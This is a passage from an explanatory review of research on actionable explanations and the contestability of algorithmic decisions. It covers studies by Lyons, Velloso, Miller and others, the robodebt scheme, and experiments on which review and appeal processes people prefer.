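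The participants were choosing what to say to somebody else. A real applicant might be more willing to accept a tactless suggestion if it led to a loan, or might resent it more. By 2023, when the work appeared in a journal, Lyons had joined the team and they had extended it to decisions about employees. Participants again preferred directive explanations, and this preference again depended on the person and the situation.

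Later research gives the complaint about condescension a firmer basis. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that recourse methods must give advice that is feasible for the particular person, as well as excluding impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and accounting for how one change causes another. Otherwise, the advice puts the burden of change on individuals and can make structural obstacles look like personal failings. Evan would need a 40% pay rise, but whether that is useful advice depends on the jobs available nearby, any health problems and who else Evan has to look after, none of which is in the loan application.

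### Measuring whether advice is usable

Researchers often called their explanations "actionable" based on their own intuition. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the people who receive an explanation should judge whether it is actionable. It defines an explanation as actionable if people can use it to work out how to change the decision. The research grant also funded this work, and Velloso was again a co-author.

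They reviewed questionnaires from fields such as patient education, management research and computer security, and reduced 22 candidate questions to seven. Recipients rate how far the information:

- is clear and easy to understand
- helps them understand the reasons for the decision
- is relevant to their personal circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- lets them find and correct misunderstandings about their situation
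- lets them identify at least one feasible action
- lets them break an action down into steps

The question about social appropriateness deals with the objection that participants had raised to the advice about getting a better job.

The researchers tested the questionnaire with 165 people in two groups, using scenarios about loans and about employees whom a model predicted would resign. One group saw pairs of explanations and chose the more actionable one, without being given a definition of "actionable". The other group rated the same explanations with the questionnaire. The explanations included counterfactual and directive ones, as well as prototypical ones, which present a typical case from the data and leave the reader to make the comparison.

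The group that compared pairs ranked directive explanations first, counterfactual ones second and prototypical ones last. In the questionnaire, directive and prototypical explanations scored significantly differently on all seven questions for loans and on five for employees.

The questionnaire was much less successful at telling directive explanations from counterfactual ones. Their ratings differed significantly on only two questions for loans and one for employees. The question about breaking an action into steps separated them in both cases, but that is not a very demanding test, since directive explanations provide actions by definition. One participant suggested a reason the other questions did not separate them, which is that most people already have some idea of how to improve a credit score, so a counterfactual may be enough of a hint. On this evidence, the questionnaire can identify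 an explanation that gives people little to act on, but is less useful for choosing between two reasonably good ones.

In the employee scenarios, participants imagined themselves as the employee's supervisor, so the explanation was about somebody else, and the question about personal circumstances did not separate the three types. Singh and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire may need adapting to each field. They also stressed that it measures perceived actionability. Nobody in the study had to follow the advice, and a plan that looks feasible can still fail. A stronger test would follow real applicants to see which explanations led to a different decision. The article appeared in a journal in 2025.

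Recourse does not fully answer the question about misunderstandings. An applicant who pays off a car loan to qualify accepts the bank's rule and changes to meet it. But if the bank has recorded a debt that the applicant never owed, the applicant has nothing to change, and the bank needs to correct its decision. Lyons studied this problem, known as contestability, with Miller and Velloso.

### Newer forms of AI

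Since 2025, Velloso's studies of people and AI have covered more than software that approves or refuses requests. A 2025 CHI paper is about how people's beliefs about the causes of an AI decision affect their trust in the system. Its title includes the remark "It's Not the AI's Fault Because It Relies Purely on Data". People who reason this way may trust a system that has treated them badly and be less inclined to object.

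Language models can also influence people without making any decision about them, as with the AI summaries in a 2026 paper listed by the University of Melbourne. Someone reading a summary may have no particular moment to ask for an explanation, unlike a loan applicant, who knows that the bank has refused. When several models share an interface, a user may also have to work out which one produced an answer.

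*I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025), which Velloso co-wrote, explores meetings in which a virtual AI agent stands in for someone who is absent. Colleagues can ask the agent questions and get information they need for a decision. The absent person later watches a recording from the agent's position, as if they had been in the room, and can add their own contributions.

The researchers found that people at the meeting could use the agent to involve an absent colleague, who felt included afterwards. The study was a proof of concept and also raised concerns about trust, privacy and ethics. If the agent gives a wrong answer and the meeting acts on it, the person it represents will find out only when they watch the recording.

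## Studies of how people contest algorithmic decisions

Miller's *Students* page lists Henrietta Lyons's doctorate on contestability among his completed supervisions, with Velloso as co-supervisor. Lyons is the first author of the resulting papers, but their findings and views are those of all the authors. She had trained in law and worked in several Australian government departments and agencies, and the earliest paper draws on this background.

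### Borrowing from administrative law

In Houston, Texas, a school district used a statistical system to judge teachers by their students' predicted progress, and it ended some teachers' contracts on that basis. Twelve teachers and their union sued and won. The company behind the system had kept its methods secret, so the teachers had no meaningful way to challenge their dismissal.

In *Designing for Contestation*, a paper for a 2019 workshop, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) cited this case as a reason to study administrative law, which governs officials' decisions about individuals. Officials also tend to make decisions in private, and Australia has spent about forty years refining the ways people can challenge those decisions.

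Suppose an agency plans to cancel someone's welfare payment. Good practice is to warn the person first and let them respond. The agency's decision notice explains how to seek a review, and the person can ask for a statement of the facts, evidence and reasons behind the decision. The agency usually reviews its own decision first. If it upholds the decision, a tribunal can reconsider the facts, law and policy and substitute its own decision. A court can only consider whether the agency acted lawfully and, if it did not, order it to decide again.

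Lyons and her supervisors turned each of these steps into questions for designers. For example, they asked whether an algorithm reviewing another's decision would give the same answer, and whether a system that had relied on a wrong input could decide again without it. They drew up the list informally, from Lyons's experience and brainstorming, and acknowledged that it raised more questions than it answered.

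Appeals also deal with one person at a time, so a tribunal can correct one wrong score without noticing that the software marks down a whole group. In Australia, bodies such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate such patterns, and Lyons and colleagues suggested that audits could do the same for algorithms. Huggins (2021), a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, argues that judicial review and regulation must themselves evolve for people to be able to contest automated government decisions.

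### What 65 submissions said about contestability

In April 2019 the Australian government published a draft AI ethics framework with eight voluntary principles. The seventh was contestability, which the draft described as an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm that affects a person. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, believed this was the first such framework to make contestability a separate principle, and they used the public's responses to find out what people understood the word to mean.

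The government received more than 130 written submissions and published 116. Lyons read all 116 and searched them for terms such as "appeal", "redress" and "compensation", which appeared in 65. She then labelled the relevant passages and grouped the labels into themes. Most submissions came from academics and the private sector, including Microsoft and Adobe. The study is therefore better evidence of what those who would run review processes think than of what people subject to the decisions want. Lyons and colleagues said future work should ask the people most likely to be affected.

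The first theme was how the submissions differed on what contestability is. Some described it as a democratic right, others as a means to fairness or accountability. The difference matters because a company that sees contestability only as a way of being transparent could publish an explanation and offer no appeal.

Submitters agreed more on the second theme, that contestability protects individuals against powerful decision makers. Many wanted contestability written into law, and many wanted redress for people whose challenges succeed, such as a new decision or compensation. Several also objected to leaving all the work to the victims. Bias is hard to see from a single case, so they asked for independent oversight, monitoring and audits as well.

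The third theme was that contesting an algorithm's decision should be much like contesting a person's. Submissions proposed complaints procedures, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts, and several insisted on a human reviewer. Only a few, including one from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, discussed designing the AI system itself to let people object. None described what a person would do to lodge an appeal, such as filling in an online form or sending a letter.

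### Recourse, robodebt and explanations

Lyons and colleagues argued that contestability is broader than recourse. With recourse, a refused borrower learns what to change, which assumes that the refusal was correct. Other researchers had already proposed appeals for decisions based on faulty or incomplete data. Lyons and colleagues argued that contestability also requires a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing it.

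The submissions support the distinction. Some submitters wanted people to be able to challenge a system's training data, its decision rules or its effects on a group, none of which a borrower can change by paying off a car loan. But several also doubted that individuals could challenge a complex or secret system in this way. The broader right is probably most useful to people who have the support of a lawyer, an expert or an organisation.

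The paper's main evidence that contestability should be "the last line of defence" is the Australian scheme known as robodebt. Over four years, the government automatically compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people notices of supposed debts. It pressed recipients to disprove these debts, although the law required the government to prove them. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, but the government kept using the system, and many others never appealed. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund the money only after a class action.

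Robodebt clearly shows that successful appeals can leave a bad system running. It is weaker evidence against contestation in general, because a legal challenge did end the scheme, although people brought it as a group rather than individually. It also complicates another of the paper's arguments, that review processes designed for human error may not suit algorithms. The tribunal was one of those older processes, and it did identify wrong debts, but its rulings had no effect on the letters sent to everyone else.

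The argument about older processes is more persuasive where the software is harder to understand. A human reviewer can check whether a bank recorded the right income, but it is less obvious how to check a model's reasoning, or whether to start again and by what rules. Automated systems can also produce more disputed decisions than reviewers can handle. Lyons and colleagues suspected that submitters favoured human review partly because it was familiar, and borrowed the term "humanity-fetishism" for the belief that human judgment is special. They mentioned a proposal by the legal scholar Marco Almada for a trusted third party's algorithm to carry out reviews, but expected it to attract the same complaints as the original decision. These points don't show that existing reviews fail, but hardly any of the submissions addressed whether they would work.

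People need an explanation to have grounds for contesting a decision, but an explanation may not be enough. Lyons and colleagues warned that a counterfactual explanation was unlikely to contain enough information to contest a decision in court. A borrower who learns that another $3,000 of income would have secured the loan still does not know whether the income rule was lawful. The organisation being challenged also usually writes the explanation and could word it to discourage appeals.

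The directive explanations Velloso was working on in the same period have the same limitation. In an article for general readers, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) suggested letting people check and correct the information a system holds about them, which could prevent some disputes. They also urged designers to reduce the need to contest decisions.

### Measuring which reviews people prefer

In *Fair and Responsible AI*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021) argued for studying the details of a review process. Psychologists had found that people care about how an organisation reaches a decision as well as the result, and that an appeal seems less fair when the original decision maker hears it. A badly designed appeal might therefore achieve little.

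The researchers used a choice-based conjoint experiment to find out which designs people prefer. Participants saw two review processes side by side and chose one. The researchers randomly varied features of each process, such as the reviewer and the waiting time. Because a human reviewer was as likely to come with a long wait as with a short one, they could separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the wait.

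As a hypothetical example, if participants chose reviews by a human 65% of the times they appeared and reviews by an algorithm 35%, the average effect of replacing the algorithm with a human would be 30 percentage points.

The 65% figure does not mean that 65% of people prefer a human. Suppose two participants care mainly about speed and choose the human when both reviews are equally fast, while a third always chooses the algorithm. If a pair offers one reviewer of each kind, and each review is equally likely to be fast or slow, the first two participants pick the human three times out of four and the third never does. The average is one half, so the type of reviewer seems to make no difference, even though two of the three participants prefer a human.

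Lyons, Senuri Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso used this method in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), varying who carries out the review, whether the person appealing can participate, and how long the review takes. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt write in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) that the rejected borrowers in the 2022 study gave more weight to the type of review and its speed than to the reviewer's identity.

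In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) asked why people want a human to review algorithmic decisions. They theorised that people want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable outcome, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants also valued interacting with the reviewer because it gave them a chance to influence the result and make sure the reviewer understood them.

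Someone whose circumstances don't fit the form needs a reviewer who can take in new facts. But a reviewer whom people can influence may also respond to charm or persistence, which would favour applicants who argue well.

### Whether the preferred review is a better one

A conjoint experiment measures which process people choose, which may not be the most accurate one. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that including a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. They studied human involvement in the original decision rather than on appeal, but a reviewer with the power to overturn correct decisions could also reduce accuracy. National Australia Bank had warned in its submission on the ethics framework that human reviewers could introduce bias and that their decisions might be hard to reproduce.

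Wang and colleagues tested directly whether people value an appeal for the errors it corrects. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each. The systems varied in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and in five other features. The effects on people's choices were:

| Change to the hiring system | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
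| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

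Job seekers valued an appeal nearly the same amount from the lowest error rate to the highest. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues concluded that people may value such rights partly for their own sake. But the job seekers knew only that a review was available, not how often it corrected mistakes, and some may have doubted that it would.

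Job seekers valued audits least of the protections, yet Robodebt and the Houston case both suggest that individuals need someone to examine the whole system. This is a problem for anyone who wants to design review processes around what people prefer. People choosing for themselves have little reason to favour a safeguard that mostly benefits others.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) present a more serious challenge in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. In a large online experiment on decisions to remove users' social media content, they tested whether several forms of appeal made users see the decisions as fairer, more accountable and more trustworthy, or feel more in control. None of the designs did better on any of these measures than having no appeal.

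This is consistent with the conjoint results, because people can prefer one kind of review to another and still feel no better treated by it. But it is a reason not to assume, as the older psychology had suggested, that an appeal will make a decision seem fairer. This may be because users objected in their appeals not only to the particular decision but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal about one post cannot settle those wider complaints. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports follow-up workshops in which users wanted representation, better communication and more compassion.

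### What decision subjects say they need

Interviews can reveal needs that researchers did not think to include in an experiment. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. They based the interviews on a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not yet deployed, to estimate whether a reported home was an illegal holiday rental.

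Each participant read a mock letter from their own city. The letter said the city had found their home to be an illegal rental, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave a phone number for objections. Participants then saw an information sheet about the system, which listed the factors behind the result with numerical weights, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

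All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not tell from the weights. A street code cannot justify a fine, even if it may explain how the software reached its score. One participant said there had to be "a concrete reasoning behind it". Participants wanted the city to name the rule they had broken and show its evidence.

Participants' interest in the software itself depended on what they could do with the information. Those who knew little about AI mostly saw no use for technical details in an appeal, while those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question how the city had built the system. Some participants began to doubt the whole system when they imagined being falsely accused of renting out a home, because it is hard to prove that something did not happen. People who received robodebt letters faced the same problem.

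Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, as in the studies by Lyons and colleagues. They thought that a person could handle unclear cases and that an AI reviewer could not change the result. Many also wanted the reviewer to understand AI, and many asked for an independent third party who could ask questions for them. They thought it would be better to challenge the system itself as a group. One participant would not try to discredit the AI over a single letter, but would consider joining others if several people they knew had received one.

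Such help costs money, and cities often automate because they are short of staff. Yurrita and colleagues pointed out that the savings from automating the first decision may not cover the cost of the reviews that follow. Their participants were also better placed than most people to contest a fine, since all had university degrees. Even so, a few admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, so few people could end up using the same information if a real city published it.

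Participants wanted the right to object, but thought it unfair to have to correct the city's mistakes. A few asked for compensation for their time. One wanted city employees to contest the AI's result before sending any letter. Another suggested that the city contact the owner and discuss why the system had flagged the home before issuing a warning. If the system was wrong, the reviewer would stop it from flagging that person again.
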